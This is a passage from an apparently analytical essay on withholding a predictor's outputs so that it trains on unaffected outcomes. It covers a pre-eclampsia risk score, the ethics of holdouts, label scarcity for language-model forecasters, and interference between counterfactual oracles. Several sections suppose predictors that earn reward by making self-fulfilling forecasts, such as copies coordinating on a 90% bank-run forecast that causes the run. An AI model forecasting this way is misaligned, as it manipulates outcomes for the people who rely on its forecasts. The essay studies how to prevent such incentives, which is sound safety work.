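The usefulness assumption can fail if we count only cases of pre-eclampsia. If every ASPRE score were twice as high, more women would get aspirin and fewer would develop pre-eclampsia, so the inflated scores would beat the correct ones, which the assumption rules out. The assumption is reasonable when we also count the harm from unnecessary treatment, or when doctors can treat only a fixed number of people, so that inflating every score doesn't change who gets treated.

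Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also claim that it is "essentially impossible" to avoid a lasting error without a holdout. They support this by showing that many different versions of f fit the same outcomes from people with scores. This argument is convincing where nobody records treatments. They concede that other methods may be preferable if better records are available or f does not drift, and without drift it is best to keep a well-fitted old score.

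### The pre-eclampsia score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the cost function to ASPRE in a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year. They assume an update every five years, so N is 400,000, and count cases of pre-eclampsia as the cost. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they consider most at risk, whether or not they have the score, so the score only changes which women get it.

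They calculate k1 from a published study of 8,775 women, 239 of whom developed pre-eclampsia. They estimate that doctors who chose 10% of the women by existing guidelines would include about 20% of those who developed pre-eclampsia. The calculation assumes that aspirin prevents 63% of cases among the women who take it. The text describes aspirin as reducing the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but the formula multiplies the risk by 0.37. This gives a risk of 2.354% for a woman whose score is withheld.

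They needed a learning curve for k2, but the original ASPRE data are not public, so they simulated similar data. They trained scores on samples of different sizes and measured the risk among the 10% of women whom each score ranked highest. They then estimated the best holdout size in two ways, each with 120 training sizes.

The parametric method assumes that the learning curve has the form c + a/n^b. After each estimate of k2, it next tests the training size expected to narrow the confidence interval for the best holdout size the most. The emulation method fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, to the total cost. It next tests the size with the greatest expected improvement on the lowest cost found so far, and stops when that improvement is too small to matter.

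| Method | Best holdout | Expected cases over five years | Range of plausible sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 12,684 | 8,177 | 10,811 to 14,556 |
| Emulation | 13,313 | 8,164 | 9,210 to 17,619 |

The parametric range is a 90% confidence interval for the best size, while the emulation range contains the sizes that have more than a 10% chance of costing less than the chosen size.

The abstract recommends a holdout of around 10,000 people, while the detailed analysis recommends around 12,000 pregnancies, or 3% of the total. The expected number of cases varies so little with holdout size in this range that the difference hardly matters.

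In a separate simulation, the parametric method was more precise when the learning curve had the assumed form. When the curve had a hump, meaning that more data temporarily worsened the score, the total cost had two low points. The parametric method gave an estimate between them, where the cost was far from its lowest, while the emulation method found both. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest using both methods when the curve's shape is uncertain, and preferring emulation if the results disagree. In *OptHoldoutSize*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues provide both methods as an R package.

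When scores are withheld from 12,684 women, the updated score lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia to 2.034% for women who receive it. That is 0.32 percentage points below the risk in the holdout, which implies about 41 extra cases there.

This difference is probably too large, because the two risks come from different groups of women. About 2.7% of the women in the study behind k1 developed pre-eclampsia. The calculation of k2 starts from a lower rate of 2.4% in the original ASPRE data (1,426 cases in 58,974, according to Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues in *Package 'OptHoldoutSize'*). Even a score no better than the guidelines would therefore appear to reduce the risk. If the 2.4% rate applies to both groups, k1 is about 2.11% (2.418% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.63)), and the holdout causes about 10 extra cases instead of 41.

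Correcting k1 in this way lowers the estimated harm of withholding a prediction, so the best holdout becomes larger, roughly doubling if the learning curve stays the same. The recommendation of 12,000 is therefore best read as a demonstration of the method. A health service using the method would need to estimate both risks from its own patients.

### Whether withholding is ethical

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that a holdout "appears ethically tenuous" but argue that not having one is often worse. A holdout confines the harm to the people in it, while a biased or outdated score harms patients throughout the population. By their figures, 12,684 women each accept an extra risk of about 1 in 300 so that 387,316 others can have an accurate score.

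A doctor could accept all the numbers in this argument and still reject the conclusion. Her duty is to her current patient, and she would be withholding information that might help that patient for the sake of future ones. The usual justification for random assignment in clinical trials is that experts don't know which option is better, and this no longer applies once a hospital knows that a score helps.

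One reply is that random selection is fair because each woman has the same 3.2% chance of having her score withheld. But a woman in the holdout usually gets nothing in return, because the updated score will serve women who become pregnant later. A better reply is that the score could have helped her only because developers trained it on earlier women who had no score. Women in the holdout would provide the same kind of data for later patients.

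A holdout is also easier to defend just before an update, when the old score is most out of date and withholding it probably does the least harm. If the score has drifted badly enough, doctors may not know whether it still helps, which restores some of the usual justification for a trial.

Asking for consent would answer part of the objection, but refusals can skew the labels. Suppose 10% of women have an 8% risk and the rest have a 2% risk, for an average of 2.6%. If half of the high-risk women refuse to take part, the rate in the holdout is only 2.3%. Reweighting can correct this only if the developers' records identify the women at high risk.

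The hospital should ask women for consent before the random draw. Those who refuse would always get their scores, and the draw would still be fair among those who agree. Telling a woman after the draw that her score is hidden could change her behaviour, since she can buy aspirin without a prescription. The hospital could tell her in advance that her score might be hidden and not reveal the result of the draw, though some patients will reasonably want to know it.

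**One missed warning may be fatal.** Suppose 1 patient in 10,000 has a condition that is fatal if untreated and that doctors would miss without the score. Withholding the score from 12,000 patients would cause about one death. That averages only 0.0001 deaths per withheld case, so it barely affects the calculation if a death counts the same as any other bad outcome.

Giving a death more weight raises k1 and makes the best holdout smaller. But the formula gives a holdout of at least one prediction for any finite k1, so it cannot be used to show that withholding is wrong. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. In those settings they treat k1 as infinite and accept that the score will be far from optimal. They find holdouts easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay or minor sexually transmitted infections,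 where a missed warning does little harm and doctors often find the cases anyway.

Developers therefore have to decide which patients may go without a score before they calculate how many should. If the existing score can identify patients for whom a missed warning could be fatal, the hospital can exclude them from the random holdout, though it will then have no unaffected labels for them. If the score cannot identify those patients, the hospital should not withhold scores at all.

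## Training on few unaffected labels

Suppose a forecasting site answers 2,000 questions a month and withholds 1% of its forecasts, which gives it 20 unaffected labels a month. If 10% of the events happen, an estimate of that rate from 20 labels has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. At this pace, the site needs 500 months, or nearly 42 years, to collect 10,000 labels. Hudson similarly argues that when decision-makers try out actions at random, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

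The labels also arrive late. If questions take three months to resolve, this month's 20 labels are for forecasts made three months ago, and 60 more forecasts have no outcome yet.

Checking a predictor also uses up labels. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) calls forecasting "especially sample-hungry", because the right answer is a probability but each outcome is a yes or a no. If events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% beats a forecast of 60% by 0.01 in expected Brier score, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.09. The site needs about 340 labels, which takes 17 months of withholding, before the expected advantage is twice its standard error.

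### Starting from old outcomes

Developers can train on outcomes from before deployment and use the withheld cases only to correct the model's forecasts. A year of withholding gives the site 240 labels, enough to estimate one number reasonably well. Suppose this model's forecasts average 10%, but 16% of events now happen. The labels give an estimate of the new rate with a standard error of 2.4 points, so the developers can see that the forecasts are too low and raise them all.

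This works if the old model's errors are about the same everywhere. Suppose half the questions are about politics, where the rate has risen to 22%, and half are about sport, where it is still 10%. A single correction moves both sets of forecasts to 16%, which leaves the politics forecasts 6 points too low and makes the sports forecasts, which were right before, 6 points too high. If the developers corrected each of ten topics separately, they would have 24 labels per topic, and each correction would have a standard error of about 7.5 points.

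The method doesn't reward the predictor for influence, provided that no earlier version affected the old outcomes. But to check whether the model forecasts what would happen with its forecast hidden, we need withheld cases where publishing the forecast would have affected the outcome. If publishing affects the outcome for one question in ten, only about two of each month's 20 labels come from such cases.

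### Withholding more where less is at stake

The site can also withhold more forecasts on questions where a missing answer does little harm. Suppose it withholds forecasts on 20% of 1,000 low-stakes questions and 2% of 1,000 high-stakes ones, which gives 200 low-stakes labels and 20 high-stakes labels. To make these labels represent all 2,000 questions, the developers again weight each one by the inverse of its withholding rate (inverse-probability weighting), so each low-stakes label gets a weight of 5 and each high-stakes label a weight of 50.

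The large weights make the average less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 2,000² / (200 × 5² + 20 × 50²) ≈ 73.

The 220 weighted labels therefore give about as much precision as 73 equally weighted ones. With an event rate of 10%, the standard error of the weighted average is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for 220 equally weighted labels. A single high-stakes event moves the weighted average by 2.5 points.

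| Low-stakes rate | High-stakes rate | Labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 2% | 220 | 73 |
| 100% | 2% | 1,020 | 78 |
| 20% | 4% | 240 | 133 |
| 11% | 11% | 220 | 220 |

Withholding every low-stakes forecast adds 800 labels but raises the effective size only from 73 to 78. Adding 20 high-stakes labels instead raises it to 133. But the effective size describes only the overall average. A model that can tell the two kinds of question apart still learns the low-stakes rate from all 200 low-stakes labels.

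Developers sometimes cap large weights to reduce noise. A cap of 20 would double the effective sample size to about 151, but high-stakes questions would then count for 29% of the total weight instead of half. If 20% of high-stakes events and 5% of low-stakes events happen, the weighted average would be 9.3% instead of the correct 12.5%.

Weighting requires a known withholding rate above zero for every question. If the developers rate the stakes before the predictor answers, it has no incentive to change its forecast to affect that rate. If the rate depends on the forecast, the weights must cancel the difference exactly, and a cap on the weights can prevent that. In the earlier example, developers withheld 10% of forecasts up to 50% and 5% of higher ones, so the weights should be 10 and 20. With a cap of 10, a predictor that believes 60% again earns almost twice as much on average by forecasting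 50%.

### Correcting exposed labels with withheld ones

The site also collects 1,980 exposed labels a month, but the developers can't improve their estimate of a single average by estimating the bias of these labels from the withheld cases and subtracting it. If 16% of the published events happen and 10% of the withheld ones do, the estimated bias is 6 points. Subtracting it from 16% gives 10% again, which is as uncertain as the estimate from the 20 withheld labels alone.

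Exposed labels help when their bias is simpler than what the developers want to estimate. Suppose the developers want the event rate in each of ten topics, and publishing a forecast changes the event's probability by the same number of percentage points in every topic. After a year they have 24 withheld and 2,376 exposed labels per topic. If they estimate each topic's rate from its withheld labels alone, the standard error is 6.1 points. If they estimate the differences between topics from the exposed labels and the common shift from all 240 withheld labels, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

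But suppose publication raises the chance by 10 points in finance and has no effect elsewhere. The average shift is then 1 point, so the corrected finance rate is still 9 points too high. A year of withheld labels probably wouldn't reveal this error, because it would include too few finance labels to measure the rate precisely. The developers would be relying on an assumption they couldn't test, that the shift is the same in every field.

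Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, offer some support for learning from exposed cases. One of their examples is a routing app that shows its predictions only to selected drivers in San Francisco. They prove limits on how much error the app's model can have for all Bay Area drivers after retraining on the selected ones. The limits depend on the number of drivers in the sample and the share who changed their route. They also show that retraining on distorted samples can tighten such limits. The limits are useful when few people react, but they don't remove the bias or the incentive.

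A correction can be right on average and still reward influence. In the earlier example of small firms, half fail if lenders see no forecast, but 90% fail if lenders see a forecast above 52%. Suppose the predictor gives forecasts of 50% and 55% equally often. Its average Brier score is 0.02 lower (better) on published cases than on withheld ones, so the developers add 0.02 to every published score.

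| Forecast | Score if withheld | Score if published | Published score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2700 |
| 55% | 0.2525 | 0.2125 | 0.2325 |
| Average | 0.2513 | 0.2313 | 0.2513 |

The corrected average matches the withheld one, but training still favours the 55% forecast that ruins the firms. Lower scores are better, and adding the same constant to both scores cannot change which is lower. The developers could instead correct each forecast separately, adding nothing to the first score and 0.04 to the second. The exposed labels would then cancel out, and only the withheld labels would determine which forecast training favours.

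A safer design keeps exposed outcomes out of the predictor's error. The developers train a second model on the exposed labels, freeze it, and give its output to the predictor as an input. They then train the predictor only on withheld labels, so training doesn't reward it for influencing exposed outcomes. If the second model has learned self-fulfilling patterns, training on the withheld labels will make the predictor rely less on the second model's output, though this will take a while with 20 labels a month.

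### Pooling related questions

Developers can also use data from all topics to improve the estimate for each one. With 24 withheld labels per topic, each observed rate has a standard error of about 6.1 points. If the true rates typically differ from the overall average of 10% by only 4 points, the best estimate for each topic lies about 70% of the way from its observed rate to that average. The typical error then falls to about 3.3 points.

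Pooling helps only if the topics are similar. A topic with a true rate of 30% would get an estimate of 16% on average, so pooling can hide the unusual risks that people most want to know about.

Pooling labels doesn't reward influence if every label in the pool is unaffected. This is harder to ensure when questions are related, because a published answer to one can affect the outcome of another. Rubi and Johannes expect users to ask the same question repeatedly in different words.

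### How many questions language-model forecasters have used

Several groups have recently trained language models to forecast real events. The model typically reads news from before a certain date, reasons about a question and gives a probability, and the developers reward it according to the outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Their best model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.199. It reached 0.190 when they added about 100,000 automatically written questions and combined seven forecasts into one. They used each question only once, because repetition led to severe overfitting. A site with 20 labels a month therefore can't count on making up for the shortage by training on the same labels repeatedly.

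Smaller training sets have also helped. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions and improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) built its training environment from just over 2,100 resolved questions and reports 30–40% better calibration. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) used 1,028 events.

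*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training a model on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Further training steps brought no improvement. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues made 52,183 questions from news articles and added 2,000 from Metaculus. Their results kept improving as the number of questions grew.

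| Work | Training questions | Time to collect at 20 a month | Withholding rate to collect them in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | 4.3 years | 4% |
| Afifi and colleagues | about 2,100 | 9 years | 9% |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 | 21 years | 21% |
| Mantic | about 10,000 | 42 years | 42% |
| Chandak and colleagues | about 54,000 | 226 years | impossible |

These projects used different models and tests, so the table doesn't show how accuracy depends on the number of questions. The quality of the questions also matters, since Chandak and colleagues got better results from 10,000 carefully filtered questions than from 30,000 that they had only edited to remove hints about the answer.

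None of these projects trained on a random holdout. They used past events. *Future-as-Label* describes such outcomes as independent of the model and does not test feedback after deployment. That is reasonable for a research model whose forecasts nobody reads, but the results show only how many labels such models can use, not how well they would learn from withheld cases.

Withheld labels also lose value over time. Chandak and colleagues point out that a fixed set of questions becomes less useful when developers adopt a newer base model, because the model's original training data may include the outcomes. If the site changes its base model every year, it may never have many more than 240 usable labels. The newer model's original training data may also include outcomes that the site's published forecasts influenced, and the holdout cannot prevent that.

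### Getting more from each question

Ye and colleagues had their model forecast the same event on several dates, using only the news available on each date. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Training with one date per event improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.668, and training with several dates improved it to 0.626. These scores are higher than the others because they add up the squared errors over all possible answers. A site can do the same with withheld questions if it hides every forecast about an event until the outcome is known. The tasks still share 1,028 outcomes, so they provide less information than 3,965 independent labels would.

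Their training method, GRPO, also compares several forecasts for the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. This removes some of the noise from lucky and unlucky outcomes. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average leaves the expected direction of training unchanged, but that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, can shift the forecast that training aims for. If a yes-or-no event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around 80%, their formula gives a target of about 94%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports a similar problem, with 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90% when the division was used, compared with 7.9% without it.

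The proof assumes that the forecasts don't affect the outcome, which is true of a withheld question because nobody sees its forecasts. On a published question, people see one forecast, and the method scores the others against an outcome that this one may have caused. Suppose the model makes four forecasts of the chance of a bank run, three of 20% and one of 90%. If the site publishes the 90% forecast and a run follows, training favours 90%, although the bank would probably have survived if the site had published 20%.

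Market prices can give more information per question than outcomes do, and they're available immediately. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning from the prices of busy prediction markets than from outcomes. For an event with a 10% chance, the outcome has a standard deviation of 30 points. If prices are typically wrong by 5 points, and their errors are independent, one price is as informative as 36 outcomes.

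Traders who read the forecast may move the market price towards it, and the predictor would then earn a reward for persuading them. The developers can avoid this by recording the price before they release the forecast, as long as no earlier forecast has reached the traders. This would work even for questions whose forecasts are published. The predictor would learn the traders' mistakes along with their knowledge, but the traders may still be the better forecasters. On the 1,265 test questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.190 for the trained model (lower is better).

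Other methods need no outcomes for training. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one, which improved the small model's Brier score (again summed over all answers) from 0.924 to 0.749. The small model may also pick up any bias the larger one learned from exposed labels.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had another language model grade the forecaster's searches, evidence and reasoning without seeing the outcome. Their best version also made the forecaster summarise its evidence as it worked, and its Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.151 on 229 questions. With the same grading and training algorithm but no summaries, the score improved only to 0.197.

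This reward gives the forecaster no credit for influencing events, but the forecaster could learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly. It's unclear how closely the grades track accuracy. Chai and colleagues found that forecasts with reasoning errors were about as likely to be right as forecasts without them. They conclude that outcomes are a poor measure of reasoning quality, but the finding could also mean that some of the graded qualities matter little for accuracy.

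### What a small holdout can do

A site with 20 withheld labels a month can't train a language-model forecaster on them alone. At that rate, collecting even 1,028 labels, the number of events in *AlphaBet*, would take more than four years. The shortage comes from the site's small number of questions as well as its low withholding rate. A service with a million independent questions a month could withhold 1% of them and collect 10,000 labels a month.

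The smaller site has to get most of its training labels elsewhere. It can start with outcomes from before deployment, then use news reports to write questions about events it has never forecast. Chandak and colleagues' method could supply thousands of these. Such labels are safest when the events have little to do with the site's published forecasts, but they are then less informative about the topics its readers care about. The site should save its withheld labels for those topics, using them to correct the general level of the forecasts and to check whether the new version is better than the old one. Collecting enough labels for that check to match the 1,265 test questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* would take more than five years.

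## Copies and other readers that affect withheld cases

A site that gets 20 labels a month from withheld cases needs all of them to be unaffected by forecasts, but hiding its own forecasts doesn't guarantee this. Readers may find a similar forecast elsewhere, or forecasts about other cases may lead them to act in ways that change a withheld case's outcome. In a random holdout, interference means any effect that predictions for other cases, or by other models, have on the outcomes of withheld cases.

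### How an equivalent forecast reaches readers

People who don't get an answer will probably rephrase the question. Rubi and Johannes point out that the training signal then comes from a world that the model's predictions on that topic did influence. Suppose the forecasting site withholds 10% of its answers and hides its forecast of a dock strike before July. A user then asks whether the port will stay open throughout June. If the site makes a new draw for the new wording, the user has a 90% chance of getting an answer that reveals the hidden forecast. The rule of one draw per event prevents this only if the site recognises that both questions are about the same event. Even then, readers might learn nearly as much from a published forecast of the port's freight traffic in June.

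Other copies and versions of a predictor can also affect withheld cases. A hospital might hide the new score while an old version still runs in an app on the ward. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Let E1 and E2 be the erasures of the two oracles' answers. The operators want E(F | E1, E2), the expected value of the quantity F when nobody reads either answer. But if they turn to the second oracle whenever the first one's answer is erased, the first oracle earns its reward for predicting E(F | E1), which includes people's reaction to the second answer. If the first oracle predicted that they would do this, it would give the wrong answer from the start.

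A rival's model is harder to deal with because the developers can't see its exposure log. Companies that train similar models on the same news will often produce similar forecasts, so a customer who subscribes to two services loses little when a forecast from one is withheld. Bengio and colleagues describe the feedback loop they want to exclude in terms of the model's own deployed outputs. Read literally, their rule would allow a rival's forecasts to shape the labels.

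People also carry forecasts from one case to another. A lender who has read thirty pessimistic forecasts about construction firms will be wary of the thirty-first firm, even without a forecast for it. A trader who reads a forecast may move a market price, and people who have never heard of the predictor then act on that price. A human forecaster who consults the model every day may publish almost the same number as the withheld forecast. An exposure log can't capture these routes, because nothing shows that the forecast came from the model by the time it reaches someone who can act on it.

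Forecasts for other cases can change the outcome of a withheld case, even when no one sees a forecast for the withheld case itself. For example, nurses who spend extra time with high-scoring patients have less time for patients in the holdout. Those patients may then do worse than they would if the hospital didn't use scores.

### Two counterfactual oracles in the same market

Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where people read the other oracle's forecast but not its own. If OpenAI's forecast would change the price, DeepMind's oracle accounts for that change, OpenAI's oracle responds to the new forecast, and so on. Rubi and Johannes argue that the only stable outcome is a fixed point. The two companies would then get the kind of self-fulfilling forecast that a counterfactual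 oracle is meant to avoid.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional companies can show how this might happen in training. A company that would make a profit of 6 without a forecast makes 4.2 plus 60% of the published forecast. A single oracle trained on withheld cases learns to forecast 6. Now suppose there are two oracles, and people always read one forecast when the other is missing. If both oracles start at 6, the profit in each one's withheld cases is 7.8. Once both have learned 7.8, the profit in those cases rises to 8.88, then to 9.53 after another round, and the forecasts approach 10.5, the same number that naive retraining would have settled on. This happens even though neither developer has trained on any case in which people read its own oracle's forecast, and neither oracle needs information about the other.

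If each developer independently withholds 5% of forecasts, both oracles' forecasts are withheld in 5% of each oracle's training cases. This lowers the final forecast only to 9.98.

When there are several fixed points, the result depends on where the oracles start. In the earlier petrol example, where the fixed points are 20% and 80%, two oracles that start at 60% will learn 80% from each other's effects, and two that start at 30% will learn 20%. A single counterfactual oracle would learn 30% from any starting point.

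Forecasts can be stable even without a fixed point. The forecast of a jam on the country road has none, but one oracle can settle on 90% and the other on 10%. When drivers see only the 10% forecast, they take the road and usually cause a jam, so the hidden 90% forecast is accurate. When they see only the 90% forecast, they stay away, and the hidden 10% is accurate too. Each oracle is therefore accurate in its own withheld cases, but on most nights drivers see two contradictory forecasts.

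A commenter on Dai's post had similarly worried that if several groups build their own stock market oracles and don't share a random number generator, the oracles will learn from each other's published outputs and eventually make manipulative predictions. Dai vaguely agreed but asked for a specific example. The profit calculation is one, though "manipulative" may be too strong a word, since neither oracle gains anything from its own influence.

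That protection weakens if the oracles are copies that reason alike. Take the earlier bank-run example, with the same scoring, and suppose that publishing the honest forecast of 20% changes nothing. If both copies answer 20%, each scores 0.84 on average when its own answer is hidden. If both answer 90%, the published answer causes the run, and the copy whose answer is hidden scores 0.99. A copy that takes the other's answer of 20% as given has no reason to switch, but one that expects the other to answer as it does would choose 90%. Rubi and Johannes call the second kind acausal, and they hope, but aren't sure, that training produces the first kind by default. If the two answers are always hidden together, answering 90% scores only 0.35 on average, so neither kind gains by doing it.

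### One random draw for all the models

Suppose three companies each withhold 5% of their forecasts, chosen independently at random. All three withhold their forecasts in 0.05³ of cases, or one in 8,000. Out of 8,000 cases, each company withholds about 400 forecasts, and readers can get a rival's forecast in all but one of those 400.

The companies might not notice that other companies' forecasts affect their withheld cases. Suppose the chance of the outcome is 50% if nobody sees a forecast and 30% if people see at least one. A company's withheld cases then average 30.05%, because people see another company's forecast in almost all of them, and its published cases average 30%. The company could easily conclude that its forecasts have no effect. Rubi and Johannes explain that removing any one oracle from a collection changes little, so an oracle that predicts what happens when only its own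 answer stays hidden is indistinguishable from an ordinary one.

If the companies use the same random number for the same case, they all withhold their forecasts in the same 5% of cases. They first have to agree on what counts as the same case. Because companies may word the same question differently, they could define cases by event and date, such as the price of a certain chip on 30 June. Each company can then compute the random number from the case's name and a shared secret key, without showing the others its forecasts.

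The withholding rates can differ. If one company withholds cases with a number below 0.05 and another withholds those below 0.02, both withhold their forecasts in 2% of cases, and the first company should train only on those. All companies must also keep the forecasts sealed until the same date, because one early release exposes the label to a forecast's influence for every company.

Within one company, a shared draw is mostly an engineering task. Every version and product has to check the same assignment before it releases a forecast. Between rivals it also requires trust, since a company that released a forecast it had agreed to withhold would have the only one on the market, just when customers would pay most for it. Customers also lose more under a shared draw, because with separate draws someone who finds one forecast missing can usually get another. A company outside the arrangement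 could still expose every label to the influence of its forecasts. Shared draws therefore seem most realistic where one body can insist on them, such as a national health service that buys scores from several suppliers.

Rubi and Johannes are more pessimistic, arguing that fixed points can arise even from one oracle that predicts a world without itself. In that world, people would build a replacement that also predicts a world without itself, and the answers would pass back down the chain until they reached a fixed point. This is another reason they want forecasts about a world where nobody can build an oracle. A shared draw aims only to provide real cases in which every participating model is silent, though people in those cases can still turn to something else.

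### How far a leak moves the labels

Suppose f is 50%, g is 30%, and a fifth of the holdout is exposed. The labels then average

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%.

This is dilution, and it causes an error equal to the exposed share times the gap between f and g. More data doesn't reduce that error, just as it doesn't when a provenance rule wrongly admits exposed labels. Dilution also makes the score look less useful. Based on the holdout, showing the score appears to prevent 16 cases per 100 patients, when it actually prevents 20.

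Developers who know what share of the withheld cases was exposed can correct for it. If the rate is 30% in the published cases and 46% in the withheld cases, and a fifth of the withheld cases were exposed, the corrected rate is (46% − 0.2 × 30%)/0.8 = 50%, with a standard error at least a quarter larger. If they wrongly believe that only a tenth were exposed, they get 47.8%. The correction also assumes that a leaked forecast affects people as much as an official one, and that the exposed cases are typical. The second assumption is doubtful, because people look hardest for a missing forecast when the case worries them.

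A constant leak doesn't build up much over repeated retraining. In the first section's treatment example, with a fifth of the holdout exposed each time, the score settles at 0.5/1.08, or 46.3%, compared with 35.7% under naive retraining.

Competition for staff time can bias the labels in the opposite direction. If patients whose scores are withheld get less attention than they would in a hospital without the score, their outcome rate might be 52% instead of 50%. The effects of leaks and competition can also cancel out on average while still distorting the labels of particular patients.

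### Withholding from whole groups

Economists and online platforms have the same difficulty when people in an experiment affect one another. A common remedy is to form groups whose members mostly affect each other and randomise whole groups. A hospital would withhold every score on a ward, and a forecasting site would withhold every forecast about a port for a month.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured interference between listings on Airbnb, the marketplace for short-term lodging. They divided listings into clusters and ran two experiments at once. In a random 25% of clusters, they assigned each listing separately to higher or ordinary platform fees. In the other 75%, they gave all the listings in a cluster the same assignment. When listings were assigned separately, higher fees appeared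 to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. By comparing the two experiments, they attributed at least 19.76% of this estimate to interference, which leaves at most about 0.277. Guests put off by a listing with higher fees probably booked a competing one, which gave the comparison group more bookings than it would have had if no listing had higher fees.

To group cases well, developers need to know how the cases affect each other. In one month, only 13.3% of Airbnb hosts searched for specific dates in their own area, and only 21.3% viewed a listing there. Holtz and colleagues inferred that hosts rarely influence each other directly and that competition for the same guests probably matters more. Developers could similarly ask who acts on a predictor's forecasts. If one lender reads all the forecasts about building firms in a town, those firms belong in one group.

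Another design, the switchback, randomises periods of time. A site could withhold all its forecasts in randomly chosen weeks, but a forecast someone read on Friday may still guide a decision on Monday. Holtz and colleagues note the same carryover on Airbnb, where guests often return over days or weeks before booking.

Developers can also withhold different shares of predictions in different groups. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* to study job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly chose what share of job seekers to assign to the programme in each of 235 local labour markets (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose the individuals. They found that after eight months, the assigned job seekers were significantly more likely to have stable jobs than those without help. But the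 gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers outside the programme, especially in weak labour markets. Overall, the programme had very little net benefit. Comparing only people within the same market would have missed much of the harm to other job seekers.

In a holdout, varying the share of withheld forecasts between groups shows how far published forecasts affect withheld cases. Suppose withheld patients have an outcome rate of 44% on wards that withhold a quarter of their scores and 48% on wards that withhold three quarters. A straight line through the two rates gives 50% for a ward that withholds every score. No ward has to withhold every score to get this estimate, but it depends on the line being straight. If staff start to ignore the score once it is missing for most patients, the rate with every score withheld could be quite different. If the two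 rates are equally precise, the standard error of the extrapolated rate is also about 1.6 times that of either one.

*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) examines what share of each group to treat. Under a realistic linear model of interference, the best random design doesn't necessarily treat whole groups alike or treat the same share of every group. This result applies to estimating a treatment's effect from the difference between two averages. Developers who mainly want labels for f have a stronger reason to withhold predictions from whole groups, because only those groups provide such labels directly.

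### The cost in precision

People in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional member provides less information. With groups of m cases and a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same group, the effective number of labels is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a health service withholds the scores of 100 patients in each of 80 clinics. If the labels within each clinic have a correlation of 0.02, the 8,000 labels provide about as much information as 2,700 independent ones, or about 1,300 if the correlation is 0.05. Holtz and colleagues also warn that cluster randomisation causes "substantial reductions in statistical power".

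Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on the size of the holdout. In the earlier example of a diluted holdout, separate draws give an average label that is 4 points too low. Suppose that withholding by clinic removes the whole error.

| Withheld patients | Typical error with separate draws | Typical error with whole clinics |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 4,000 | 4.1 points | 1.4 points |

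These figures use a correlation of 0.02. With 400 patients, the two designs are about equally good, and four clinics are too few to show how much clinics differ. With 4,000 patients, withholding by clinic is much better, because the larger sample reduces the random error but not the dilution.

### Checking a running holdout

The easiest check is to audit the assignments. An auditor uses the secret key to repeat each draw and looks for withheld cases that any version or product answered. The auditor should then search the published questions for rewordings and near-duplicates of the withheld ones, and put a sample of the withheld questions to rival models. If a rival gives anyone who asks nearly the same forecasts as the developers' predictor, many of the labels are probably exposed to those forecasts, even if the developers' own log is perfect.

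The routing-app example from Rodemann and colleagues suggests measuring the share of drivers who changed their route because of the predictions. Developers could similarly measure the share of withheld cases in which someone acted on an equivalent forecast. If the true share is 3% and there is no other interference, the leak can have moved the average label by at most 3 percentage points, even if every such action changed an outcome. But records of why people acted are often incomplete.

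Developers can also compare the outcomes of withheld cases that probably had high exposure with those that probably had low exposure. A forecasting site might separate questions that people asked in several wordings from questions they asked only once. Popular questions may concern riskier events anyway, so a difference between the groups is weak evidence of exposure by itself. If events on popular topics were 4 percentage points more common before the site's first release and are 10 points more common among withheld questions now, the extra 6 points suggest exposure, though they could also come from a change in the world that affected popular topics more.

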